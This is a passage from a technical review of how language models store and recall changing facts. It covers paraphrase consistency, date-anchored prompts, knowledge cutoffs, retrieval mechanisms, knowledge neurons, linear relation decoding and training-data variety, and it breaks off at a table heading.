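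In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that models switched to the answer in supplied text less often when the fact was a changing one, the opposite of MuLan's conclusion. Dey and colleagues trace part of the conflict to the choice of facts. DYNAMICQA used the number of Wikipedia edits as a sign of change, and 1,369 of its 2,495 "temporal" facts had an edit count of two, only one more than the static facts. Some of those edits may have been corrections, and some of the relations, such as a film's director, hardly change.

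### Agreement on current facts

*DyKnow* directly tests rewording. Mousavi and colleagues asked 24 models about 130 changing facts, such as the leaders of large economies, the teams of star athletes and the heads of major companies. They worded each question three ways, all in the present tense and without a date. The table shows some of the results as percentages. "Current" means that an answer was correct in December 2023, and "outdated" means that it had been correct earlier.

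| Model | Same answer to all three | Current, average | Outdated, average | Current under at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24 | 35 | 32 | 51 |
| Llama-2-7B Chat | 82 | 47 | 35 | 51 |
| Mistral-7B | 34 | 38 | 33 | 53 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 87 | 51 | 29 | 52 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25 | 37 | 34 | 57 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 84 | 69 | 17 | 76 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98 | 56 | 35 | 57 |
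| GPT-4 | 94 | 77 | 15 | 80 |

A model can be very consistent on facts that change, at least for famous subjects. GPT-4 was 94% consistent, and ChatGPT was even more consistent, although more than a third of ChatGPT's answers were outdated.

The two versions of Llama-2 gave the current answer under at least one wording equally often, and the two versions of Mistral did so almost equally often. The instruction-trained versions gave it more consistently across wordings. Some of that difference may come from the prompt, because only those versions received the instruction "Answer with the name only". Without it, models often wrote something irrelevant, as Llama-3-8B did in 29% of its answers. An unknown share of the disagreements is therefore between a name and irrelevant text rather than between an old answer and a new one.

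Requiring all three answers to match is also stricter than comparing pairs. If exactly two of the three matched for every other fact, Llama-3-8B's 25% would correspond to a paraphrase consistency of 25% + 75% ÷ 3 = 50%. *DyKnow* has no fixed facts for comparison, so it can't show whether change itself lowers consistency.

*DyKnow*'s automatic marking has errors too. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) checked 1,000 answers by hand and found that only 67% of those the method marked as correct were correct. Also asking models for the start date and checking it raised this share to 98%.

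TempLAMA, from *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021), contains only changing relations, so it can't be used to compare them with fixed facts either. In *Time Awareness in Large Language Models* (2024), Herel, Jirak and Mikolov tested recall of more than 8,000 events from 2018 to 2024 and found that even large models were sensitive to paraphrasing.

Bajpai, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Temporally Consistent Factuality Probing for Large Language Models*, asked about order instead of dates, such as which album Linkin Park released just before *Meteora*. Each query had eight paraphrases. Six models of 6 to 13 billion parameters gave matching answers for 13% to 65% of pairs of paraphrases, with GPT-J the most consistent, but all had accuracy below 4%. Default answers explain this pattern better than knowledge of the sequence does.

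### Putting a date in the question

Adding a date to a question should remove one source of disagreement, because "Which club did Ronaldo play for in 2019?" has one answer however often he moves. No study appears to have measured paraphrase consistency on the same questions with and without a date, but Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) come close in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*. They collected 8,746 handovers between officeholders, such as chief executives and head coaches, and compared the probabilities that four models assigned to the old and new names. The models came from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1 families and had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

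Given the plain question "Who is the [role] of [subject]?", every model preferred the old name in 53% to 54% of cases. The researchers then asked "As of [date], who was the [role] of [subject]?", with a date after the handover. Among facts for which the new name was reasonably probable, 4% to 10% switched from the old name under the plain question to the new name under the dated one. Llama-3.1-8B made 596 such switches, about one in eight of the handovers for which it had preferred the old name. Where the date didn't change the preference, a model may not have learned the new name, or the date may not have been enough to bring it up.

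The researchers also tried other prompts on those selected cases, in all of which "As of [date]" had made the new name more probable than the old one. Putting "In [date]:" before the plain question did the same in 61% to 81% of them, so the two dated wordings disagreed in 19% to 39%. An undated instruction to give the most up-to-date answer made the new name more probable in only 15% to 42%. A specific date is thus more effective than a request for current information, but the wording still matters. These figures compare two supplied names. When the models wrote freely, no prompt reliably produced the new one.

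Adding a date to questions can even lower accuracy markedly, as *Carpe Diem* (2023) found with "As of May 2023". Models also tended to repeat that date when a question asked for one. *Set the Clock* (2024) recommends adding both the target year and a few example questions with answers from that year.

A model also has to connect each answer with the right period. In *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025) tested this with 18 models and 2,003 past facts. They checked whether a correct answer, such as Barack Obama for the US presidency, was more probable after a correct date (2011) than after an incorrect one (1998). The best five models passed 72% to 83% of these comparisons. But the most reliable, the instruction-trained version of Gemma-2-27B, passed every comparison for only 6% of facts, or about 10% when dates were given only as years. This is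 a severe standard, because each fact involves hundreds of comparisons.

A question about an officeholder can have more than one correct answer even if it specifies a year. Andrew Johnson succeeded Abraham Lincoln as US president in April 1865, so both men are correct answers to "In 1865, who was president?"

### Knowledge cutoffs

Unless it looks things up, a model has no information about changes after its knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, therefore compare each answer with the officeholders before and after the cutoff. Llama-2-7B Chat, whose cutoff they put at September 2022, named Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania in 2024. Wolf was still governor at the cutoff, so the training text ended before his successor took office. The model also named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026,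 even though the club had replaced him well before the cutoff.

Language models learn recent facts less well because less text mentions them. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that accuracy was lower for newer medical guidelines, and that the training cutoff alone didn't explain the decline. *DyKnow* found a similar pattern in OpenELM-1.1B, a 2024 model whose answers dated mostly from 2012 to 2016.

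The present tense doesn't specify a date either. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models the words "In [year] there" and found the year at which "was" became less probable than "is" or "will". In 13 models without instruction training, the switch came on average within about 10 months of the cutoff. When the prompt of an instruction-trained model stated a different year, the model's answer to a direct question about the year changed in 94.6% of cases, but the switch in verb tense moved to the stated year in only 1.7%. So a prompt that states today's date may not change what "is" implies in "Who is the chief executive?". The experiment didn't test officeholders, so the effect may differ for them.

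Models can use web search to find changes after their cutoff, but they do so less reliably when a request doesn't ask about the change directly. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested eight leading models with search, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. For example, Anne Hidalgo stopped being mayor of Paris in March 2026. A direct request asked whether she was still mayor, and an indirect one asked which European mayors could sign a pledge on behalf of their cities. For people who had left office, accuracy was lower on indirect requests than on direct ones, by a median of 18.7 points at low reasoning effort and 15.0 points at high effort. The researchers kept only indirect requests for which a model without search named the former officeholder every time, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary requests. In about half of the failures, the model never searched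 specifically for whether the person still held the post.

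## How a model retrieves a fact and where wording enters

A model that answers without looking anything up has to retrieve the fact from its parameters each time it reads a question. Researchers have traced this process by switching off or replacing parts of the computation and measuring how the answer changes. Their results suggest several points where a different name or phrasing could change the answer, but few experiments test those points directly. Researchers disagree about whether a fact has a fixed place in the model.

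### The parts of a transformer

Almost all the models in this field are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the attention and MLP in each layer add to that list. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, has 28 layers, and each makes the same two additions:

new representation = old representation + attention output + MLP output

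Attention has several heads that work in parallel and can pick up different kinds of information from other tokens. In GPT-type models, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token can draw on the whole question.

The MLP, also called a feed-forward block, contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron responds to a pattern in the representation and adds a fixed list of numbers to that representation, scaled by how active the neuron is. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's representation into probabilities for the next token.

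### One query, step by step

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", for which the answer is Apple. They used GPT-J and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, with about 1,200 prompts for each that the model completed correctly. The usual sequence is as follows:

1. The model combines the tokens of the name at its last token, here "Music".
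2. MLPs in the early layers add many attributes of the subject to that token's representation.
3. Information from the relation words, "is owned by", reaches the last position in the prompt.
4. In the upper layers, attention from the last position picks out the attribute that fits the relation.

To see what the model adds in the second step, Geva and colleagues converted the representation of the name's last token into scores for words. In GPT-2, the highest-scoring words for "Iron Man" included Marvel, Avenger, suit and armor. In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. That share fell by about 88% when they switched off ten successive MLPs in the early layers, but by less than 30% when they switched off attention in the same way.

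To study the later steps, they blocked the last position from drawing on chosen words over a few neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%, while blocking the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%. The relation therefore reaches the last position before the subject's attributes do, whichever of the two comes first in the prompt. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the test in English and other languages and found a similar pattern in both, with the subject and relation reaching the last position in layers 10 to 20.

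In the last step, attention does more than copy the subject's most prominent attribute. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words suggested by the subject's representation before attention picked it out. Attention made the answer the top word in at least one layer for 68% of prompts. That figure fell to about 30% when the last position had no access to the subject, and to 32% when it had no access to the other words.

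Meng and colleagues (2022) used an earlier method, causal tracing, in which they disturbed the prompt and then restored individual internal states to see which ones brought the original answer back. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reports that these tests pointed to the middle layers at the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues stress that causal tracing is used to locate information, while their blocking tests show when it moves.

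This account is incomplete. For roughly three prompts in ten, the researchers didn't see attention pick out the answer. They also analysed only correct answers, so their results don't show which step fails when a rewording produces a wrong answer.

### Where an unfamiliar name could interfere

The first step matters most for names that split into several tokens. Pythia's vocabulary splits "Mandelbrot" into "Mand", "el", "bro" and "t", and the final "t" means nothing until the model combines it with the rest. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested whether models could write out a full name from the representation of its last token alone. The best models, which include Pythia-6.9B and Phi-2, reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. Phi-2 reproduced only 9% of random three-token sequences. Success depended more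 on how often the name appeared in training text than on how many tokens it had.

This suggests that the later steps receive a poorer representation when an alias is rare. But Morand and colleagues counted "New York City" as a failure when the original name was "NYC", so their test can't show whether two names of one entity lead to similar representations.

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for that common point by giving models prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and searching for a neuron that was strongly and consistently active at the end of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best candidate was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of 200 popular entities. For 131 entities, reversing the sign of that neuron's activity greatly reduced recall of facts about the matching entity but not about others.

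They also replaced the name in a question with "X" and switched on the entity's neuron at that position. They used 109 questions for which the model had ranked the right answer in its top five when the name was present. The right answer returned to the top five for 63% of them, compared with 2% when they switched on a different entity's neuron. They tuned how strongly to activate the neuron separately for each entity, so a fixed setting might work less well.

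Most variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron. Variants of "FBI" also led to a shared neuron of their own, as did the name of Paris in several languages. Yona and colleagues conclude that each neuron represents an entity rather than a particular string. The evidence comes from a few very famous names, and the effects were weaker and less regular in most of the other models.

In their list of neurons, Madrid and Atlético de Madrid share a neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. The names in each pair end in the same word, so some of these neurons may respond to a name's last word rather than to the entity.

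An ambiguous name can also lead the model to retrieve the wrong entity. Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B confused obscure actors with other entities that shared their surname. An alias that belongs to several people could have the same effect.

None of these experiments traces what happens inside a model when it can recall a fact under one name but not under an alias. Pythia-12B, for example, gives David Guetta's occupation correctly under that name but not under his alias Jack Back. Copying the internal representation of "David Guetta" into the "Jack Back" prompt would show whether the name is the problem. If the model then answered correctly, the later steps of retrieval must still work in that prompt.

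### Where the template and rival answers could interfere

The relation words affect the answer separately from the subject. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found attention heads in Pythia-2.8B that respond to the relation and promote a set of suitable answers, generally without favouring the right one. For "plays the sport of", such a head would promote several sports. These heads may explain how a model gives default answers to a template even when the subject is missing.

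In the larger Pythia-6.9B, one of these heads promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham, although it drew only on the relation words. The model's representations of those words already contained information from the name. When the researchers blocked the earlier transfer of information from the name to the relation words, the head promoted the same sports for every player.

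Word order could therefore matter. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model can use the name when it processes the word "sport", but in "The sport of Michael Jordan is" it can't, because "sport" comes before the name. The model can still find the answer by the main route, without this extra help. This is an inference from how attention works, since the experiment used only the first word order.

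Evidence also suggests that the main route still works when the subject and relation switch order. *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2025) swapped the internal representations of subjects or relations between prompts and found that this worked about as well as swapping the words themselves, both for "The [relation] of [subject] is" and for "Given [subject], the [relation] is". However, both templates name the relation plainly. An odd one such as "[X] expired at [Y]" might suggest a time or an expiry date instead of the intended relation.

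If the subject's representation were completely independent of the question, it should work equally well in any question. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* by replacing one entity with another. In one example, they replaced SLIB with JDeveloper in questions about who developed the software and recorded how the model's internal state changed halfway through the layers. They then added that change to a question about SLIB's programming language and compared the effect with that of replacing the name in that question.

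The experiment measured how far the probabilities shifted between two answers, Oracle Corporation and Java. Compared with predicting no shift, the transferred change reduced the error by 45% in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 49% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma-2-2B, it reduced the error by 22% without the marker that normally opens the model's input, and by 58% to 68% with it. In the smaller models, the transfer mainly reproduced shifts that both questions had in common, such as a general move towards Oracle, but didn't reliably reproduce each question's move towards its own answer. So part of what a model represents about an entity carries over between questions, but the question also shapes how the model uses it.

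A wrong answer could overtake the right one at the last step. The subject and relation may both support more than one candidate, as in the list-making experiments, where MLPs raised the scores of several answers together. Yu and colleagues followed three PopQA-style failures layer by layer, comparing the probability of the right answer with that of the wrong one the model gave after a rewording. The right answer's lead grew in the later layers when the model was given the original question, but with the rewording, the wrong answer ("film", "English" or "unknown") became more probable there. These cases were hand-picked, and a difference that becomes visible in late layers may have begun earlier.

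*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested competing answers on a larger scale by putting a false answer in the prompt and checking whether 31 models gave it or the one they had memorised. Changing only the phrasing of the question changed the rate of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. That was the largest effect, however, and a false answer in the prompt is stronger competition than a model faces in an ordinary question. Which answer a model preferred again became readable mainly in late layers.

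### Knowledge neurons

These experiments follow information through the model but don't settle where a fact is stored. One influential view places each fact in a small number of MLP neurons, called knowledge neurons. Dai and colleagues (2022) identified them by estimating how much each neuron contributes to the probability of the correct answer. They raised a neuron's activity in 20 steps from zero to its normal value, *a*, and measured the slope of the probability at each step:

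score = *a* × average slope

If a neuron's normal activity is 2 and the average slope is 0.05, its score is 0.10. Switching off only that neuron would lower the probability by about 10 percentage points. Neurons with scores above a threshold count as knowledge neurons.

If a fact has fixed neurons, this method should find the same ones however the question is worded. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this on ParaRel with GPT-2, LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They found the neurons for each wording of a fact and calculated a consistency score:

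score = neurons found under more than one wording ÷ neurons found under any wording

Suppose three wordings give the sets {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {3, 5, 6}. Together they contain six different neurons, and two of these, 2 and 3, appear in more than one set, so the score is 2/6, or 33%. A stricter score that counted only neurons found under every wording would be 1/6.

Chen, Cao and colleagues called a fact inconsistent if its score was below 10%. The table shows the percentage of facts that three versions of the method all classified as inconsistent, both at this threshold and at one set by a statistical rule to separate high scores from low ones.

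| Model | Inconsistent, fixed threshold | Inconsistent, statistical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42 | 53 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 55 | 70 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 77 | 70 |

With the fixed threshold and Dai's method, facts classed as inconsistent in LLaMA3-8B had an average score of 3%. Those classed as consistent averaged 16%, so they also had mostly different neurons for different wordings.

The researchers then tried to erase facts by setting the neurons' parameters to zero. These are their results for LLaMA3-8B, with success on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text, measured by the rise in perplexity.

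| Facts | Neurons erased | Success, original wording | Success, other wordings | Unrelated answers preserved | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| consistent | for one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| inconsistent | for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| consistent | for all wordings | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| inconsistent | for all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

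For consistent facts, erasing the neurons identified with one wording worked about as well on the other wordings as on the original. For inconsistent facts, it worked only about an eighth as often on the other wordings. This is better evidence than the overlap scores alone because it shows that the neurons had an effect specific to the wording used to identify them. But erasure failed in most cases even on the original wording, so these neurons can't be the only source of the answers.

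Chen, Cao and colleagues also weakened the strongest attention links for one wording. This reduced the activity of that wording's neurons but had little effect on the neurons for other wordings. The researchers therefore proposed "query localisation", in which the important neurons belong to the query rather than to the fact, and attention selects which ones activate.

### Objections to the neuron evidence

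The 77% figure depends on the threshold, and a fixed threshold is easier to meet for some relations than for others. Some ParaRel relations have many more templates, which gives a neuron more chances to appear twice. Suppose each neuron in a pool has a 20% chance of being selected under each wording. With two wordings, 11% of the neurons selected at least once would appear more than once, compared with 60% with eight wordings. A relation's low score may therefore reflect a short list of templates.

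The researchers report very strong statistical evidence that consistent and inconsistent facts have different scores. This result adds no information, because they used the scores to sort the facts into those two groups.

A more serious problem is noise in the method that finds the neurons. All three versions use the same basic calculation, so they may produce the same errors, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods. Measuring how much the selected neurons change after a trivial edit, such as adding a full stop, would help estimate this noise.

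The effect of rewording on the connections a model uses should be compared with a baseline. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) traced the connections that Qwen2.5-7B uses to rate sentences. On one task, the connections traced after the instruction was reworded had a 75% overlap with the original ones. The baseline, which is the overlap between two halves of the data under the same wording, was 65% to 70%, so rewording changed the traced connections no more than a new sample of data did in that task.

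*Query Circuits* (2025) also found a shared core. It traced a small set of about 500 connections for each of several wordings of one prompt, and the same 66 connections appeared in every set. The task was keeping track of names in a sentence, not recalling facts, but the result shows that different wordings can share some connections even when most of their traced connections differ.

It is also unclear whether knowledge neurons store knowledge. *Darkness Visible* (2026) repeated Dai's method on 20 prompts, with answers such as Paris, Jupiter and Au (gold). Eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although neurons that store particular facts should differ from prompt to prompt. Switching off all top 20 at once raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. The paper concludes that these neurons shape the output, partly by favouring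 common grammatical words, while attention supplies the facts. The test covers one layer and few prompts, but it supports the general objection that a neuron can influence an answer without storing the fact.

If many high-scoring neurons process grammar, different wordings would involve different neurons. The low overlap in LLaMA3-8B would then show that wording affects how the model produces an answer, but not that it stores separate copies of the fact. Another reason for caution is that the share of inconsistent facts was higher in LLaMA3-8B than in GPT-2 with both thresholds, whereas newer and larger models have generally given more consistent answers.

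### Why editing doesn't settle the location

A successful edit does not prove that a model stored the fact in the edited parameters. Supporters of the knowledge-neuron view cite editing methods such as ROME, which locate a fact and then change the parameters there, and they treat success as evidence that the location is right. But according to Geva and colleagues, Hase and colleagues (2023) could also change a fact by editing parameters outside the location that localisation methods identified. An edit can succeed by overriding the answer at a later stage, or by adding a new response that takes effect before the old one.

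This objection applies to both sides. The erasure results show where a change affects the answer, so they are evidence against the idea that the same few neurons control the answer for every wording, but they don't prove that the model stores a fact separately for each query. Similarly, an edit that carries over from one name to another shows that both names activate the changed parameters, but not that both led to the same stored fact before the edit.

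Attention may also hold part of the information. Geva and colleagues found a head whose own parameters linked the subject to the answer for 30% of the answers that attention picked out in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J. A fact may therefore be spread across early MLPs, which build up the subject's attributes, and later attention heads, which link the subject to the answer.

### Representations that cluster by template

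A model's overall internal state depends heavily on the template, but that dependence doesn't explain how consistent its answers are. Elazar and colleagues recorded the last-layer representation at the gap in each ParaRel prompt and grouped similar ones. The groups matched the templates more closely than they matched the subjects. Even for capitals, on which BERT-large was highly consistent, the representation for "The capital of France is" was usually closer to that for the same sentence about another country than to that for a rewording about France.

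Across relations, the correlation between clustering strength and consistency score was close to zero in all but one of the models. The exception was a version of BERT-large trained to fill in whole words, which had a correlation of 0.39.

A simple example shows how this is possible. Suppose a representation has two numbers, and only the first determines the answer:

| Prompt | Representation | Answer |
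|---|---|---|
| France, template A | (1, 0) | Paris |
| France, template B | (1, 10) | Paris |
| Italy, template A | (−1, 0) | Rome |

The two prompts about France are 10 units apart but give the same answer, while the template A prompts about France and Italy are 2 units apart and give different answers. A measure of overall distance would mostly reflect each prompt's second number, which has no effect on the answer.

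The same caution applies to the differences in internal activity that Bajpai and colleagues found for popular entities. Faghih and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that paraphrases change answers because they lead to different regions of a model's representation space. That may be part of the explanation, but the BERT results show that different regions often produce the same answer. A test has to isolate the part of the representation that affects the choice between answers.

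### Relations that a linear map can decode

For some relations, that part has a simple form. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tried to replace everything a model does between the subject's representation and the answer with one linear map:

answer ≈ β*W*s + *b*

Here *s* is the representation of the subject's last token in an intermediate layer. The matrix *W* and the vector *b* are the same for every subject in a relation, and β scales the subject's contribution. The researchers estimated *W* and *b* from eight examples. They then measured the map's faithfulness, meaning how often its top token matched the model's for other subjects.

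In GPT-J, a linear map matched the model's predictions for most subjects in 48% of 47 relations. It did poorly on others, such as the relation between companies and their chief executives, even though the test used only facts that GPT-J got right. GPT-J can therefore state facts correctly even when a single linear step isn't enough to retrieve them.

Rohweder and colleagues found a similar range in OLMo-3-7B, from 87.5% for countries' capitals to 7.5% for people's fathers, although the figure for capitals comes from only 24 countries. To explain the range, they measured what the model was likely to produce after "[subject] is known for", a prompt that mentions no specific relation. A linear map usually worked better for relations whose answers were more prominent in this test, with a correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations.

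The number of possible answers helps to explain the exceptions. A linear map predicted the gender of names better than the prominence of the answers would suggest, because it had only two answers to choose from. It did worse than expected on fathers, mothers and chief executives, for which almost every subject has a different answer. But most countries also have different capitals, so the number of possible answers can't account for the whole difference.

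*Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (2026) reports that one-to-one relations are almost perfectly linear in RoBERTa, ModernBERT and the older GloVe word vectors, while one-to-many and many-to-many relations are harder to fit. All the one-to-one relations it tested were grammatical, such as inflected forms of a word, so the result may reflect the difference between grammar and facts rather than the difference between one-to-one and other relations.

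The method also affects which relations look linear. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) used more examples per relation and fitted the map differently. It found that answers could be decoded linearly from subjects' representations in five models and for all five entity types it tested. The signal was strongest for people and weakest for films. A poor result from one linear method therefore doesn't show that the answer is missing from the subject's representation.

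A good result also does not show that the map has captured the exact relation. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied maps for one relation to the subjects of others in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, and found that the maps extract broad properties. For example, the map from a capital city to its country and the map from a dish to its country of origin both extract an associated country.

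These results suggest that rewording should matter less when the answer is easy to extract as soon as the model reads the subject's name, because the relation words then only have to direct the model to it. That would fit BERT-large's high consistency on capitals, but none of these studies compares linearity with paraphrase consistency. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Rohweder et al., 2026) tested the linear structure in every layer and found that it also varied with the phrasing of the relation, the model and the layer.

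## How training text decides which wordings work

Facts about a popular entity appear often in training text, and in many phrasings and contexts. An encyclopaedia, a quiz, a news report and a school essay may all mention that Paris is the capital of France. The capital of an obscure district may appear only in one sentence that several websites copy. If variety matters as well as repetition, a model could learn to complete that sentence but fail on every other wording.

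Researchers can't easily separate the effects of repetition and variety using ordinary web text, because facts that are mentioned more often also tend to appear in more wordings. A fact mentioned only three times, for example, can't appear in ten wordings. Researchers can separate the two effects by training models on text about invented people and places, because they then decide how often each fact appears and in how many wordings.

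Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases: On Entity Representations, Storage Capacity, and Paraphrased Queries*, had RoBERTa memorise statements of the form "S was born in O", then asked for the same facts in different words. Accuracy was 32% for a question, but 3% to 13% for most other paraphrases, such as those with a parenthesis or a distracting "died". Accuracy tended to fall as the wording moved further from the memorised statement. A version of RoBERTa that had not first been trained on ordinary text did much worse, so the ability to handle rewording came partly from text about other things.

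### One biography or five

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They turned each profile into a six-sentence biography, picking each sentence from about 50 templates. In the basic version, each person had one biography, the six facts always came in the same order, and the full name appeared only in the first sentence.

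They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style model from scratch on these biographies alone. They then trained it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half. Training had included the biographies of the people in the test but no questions about them. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

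The model had memorised the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. It did best on birth dates (33%), which always came straight after the name, and averaged about 5% on the other five facts. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes through the biographies, also failed.

Allen-Zhu and Li then changed the biographies and kept the model and the length of training the same:

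| Biographies per person | What varied | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| one | nothing | 9.7% |
| one | order of facts, from person to person | 4.4% |
| five | wording | 41% |
| five | order of facts | 70% |
| five | wording and order | 96.6% |

Each person appeared about 540 times in training, whether the model read one biography 540 times or five biographies about 108 times each, so the gain came from variety rather than extra exposure.

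Reordering the same sentences helped more than rewording them. To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict facts about a person from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. With one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name appeared. With five reworded and reordered biographies, it was right nearly 100% of the time before any of the six facts had appeared.

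When the facts always appear in the same order, the model can predict the employer from the birth date and university that come before it, without linking the employer to the name. A question gives only the name, so this method fails. Changing the order forces the model to rely on the name.

Including questions in the training text can also solve the problem. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the first stage of training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. Web text contains many questions and answers, so a model trained on it may need less variety than the 9.7% result suggests.

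They also trained a model that fills gaps in text, as BERT does. It did well on birth dates and subjects of study but poorly on the other facts, even with varied biographies. For a city such as "Bellevue, WA", it learned to predict one part from the other instead of from the person's name. BERT-large's inconsistency may therefore come from its training method as well as its training text.

### How celebrities help everyone else

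In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five reworded and reordered biographies. The original 100,000 people still had one biography each, with the facts in random order. They then trained the model only on questions about the celebrities. Adding the celebrities raised its accuracy on questions about the other people from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

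The celebrities' biographies made up about five-sixths of the training text. If training was no longer than before, the model learned to answer questions about each of the other people from about 90 exposures instead of 540.

This result complicates the original hypothesis, because a fact doesn't need many wordings of its own if the model has learned from other people's biographies to attach facts to names. But the added text has to be similar. Adding Wikipedia and books instead of celebrity biographies didn't solve the problem, and celebrity biographies helped less when the remaining biographies had a different format, such as a fixed order of facts.

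Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, offer a partial explanation. They trained a 44-million-parameter model on similar biographies, with a new mix of sentences in a new order each time. They tested it with sentence templates that it had never seen for the person in question. Learning had three phases:

1. The model quickly learned which answers were common overall, such as which cities appeared most often.
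2. Its performance then stopped improving for a long time. This plateau lasted almost in proportion to the number of people.
3. Finally, it learned which facts belonged to which person.

During the plateau, the model developed the attention patterns that bring information from a name to the point where the answer appears. When Zucchet and colleagues restarted training with the attention patterns of a trained model, the plateau disappeared. People who appear often in the training text may help the model build this mechanism sooner, and it then works for other people too.

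To test this, they made some people appear more often than others. The *i*-th person appeared with probability proportional to *i*<sup>−α</sup>, so everyone was equally frequent when α was 0. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8. With 64,000 people and α = 0.7, the most frequent person appears about 2,300 times as often as the least frequent.

The drawback of uneven frequency was that the model learned more slowly about the rarest people after the plateau. The best results came from training on a small group first and then on everyone equally often. Changing the order of the sentences was also crucial, and the model needed at least some variety in wording.

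### Repeated and reworded passages in larger models

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller effect of rewording in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, which tested models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. They resumed the normal training of partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, with invented passages added, such as one about a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either in identical form or with new wording each time.

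Chang and colleagues then measured the probability of key phrases in sentences copied from the passage, paraphrases of those sentences, and sentences that combined several facts. Each exposure raised the probability, which then declined until the next. Identical copies of the passage produced larger gains than reworded copies on all three kinds of sentence, including the paraphrases, but those gains faded faster. By step 2,000, the two had led to similar gains. But rewording nearly closed the gap between copied sentences and paraphrases, so what the model learned depended less on the exact words.

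The share of a gain that the model lost between two points in time followed the formula

share lost = *a* × log(*t*₂ ÷ *t*₁)

where *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the numbers of steps since the gain peaked. The model therefore lost as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. For paraphrased sentences, *a* was 0.24 with identical copies and 0.20 with reworded ones early in the 7-billion-parameter model's training. Midway through, the figures were 0.25 and 0.23, and late in training both were 0.21. Any protection that rewording gave against forgetting was therefore small.

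Lee, Huang and colleagues (*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, 2026) attribute the conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li to batch size, the number of text sequences a model processes before each update. Allen-Zhu and Li used 96, and Chang and colleagues mostly used 2,048. Lee and colleagues trained OLMo-2 models on recent documents the models hadn't seen. With a batch size of 64, repeating the original text helped for about 20 exposures, and then performance fell sharply. Adding nine paraphrases kept performance rising until about 40 exposures. With a batch size of 256, the repeated originals did about as well as the paraphrases. Larger batches contain more unrelated text, which seems to prevent the decline.

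The number of exposures may matter as much as the batch size. Chang and colleagues showed their models each passage only ten times, which might be too few for identical copies to become harmful at any batch size.

Lee and colleagues also rewrote the documents as blog posts, textbook chapters and questions with answers. These are their results for a 7-billion-parameter model with a batch size of 1,024, shown as percentage scores on multiple-choice questions. Every trained version was given the same total amount of text about the documents.

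| Training text | Facts stated in the document | Inferences from it |
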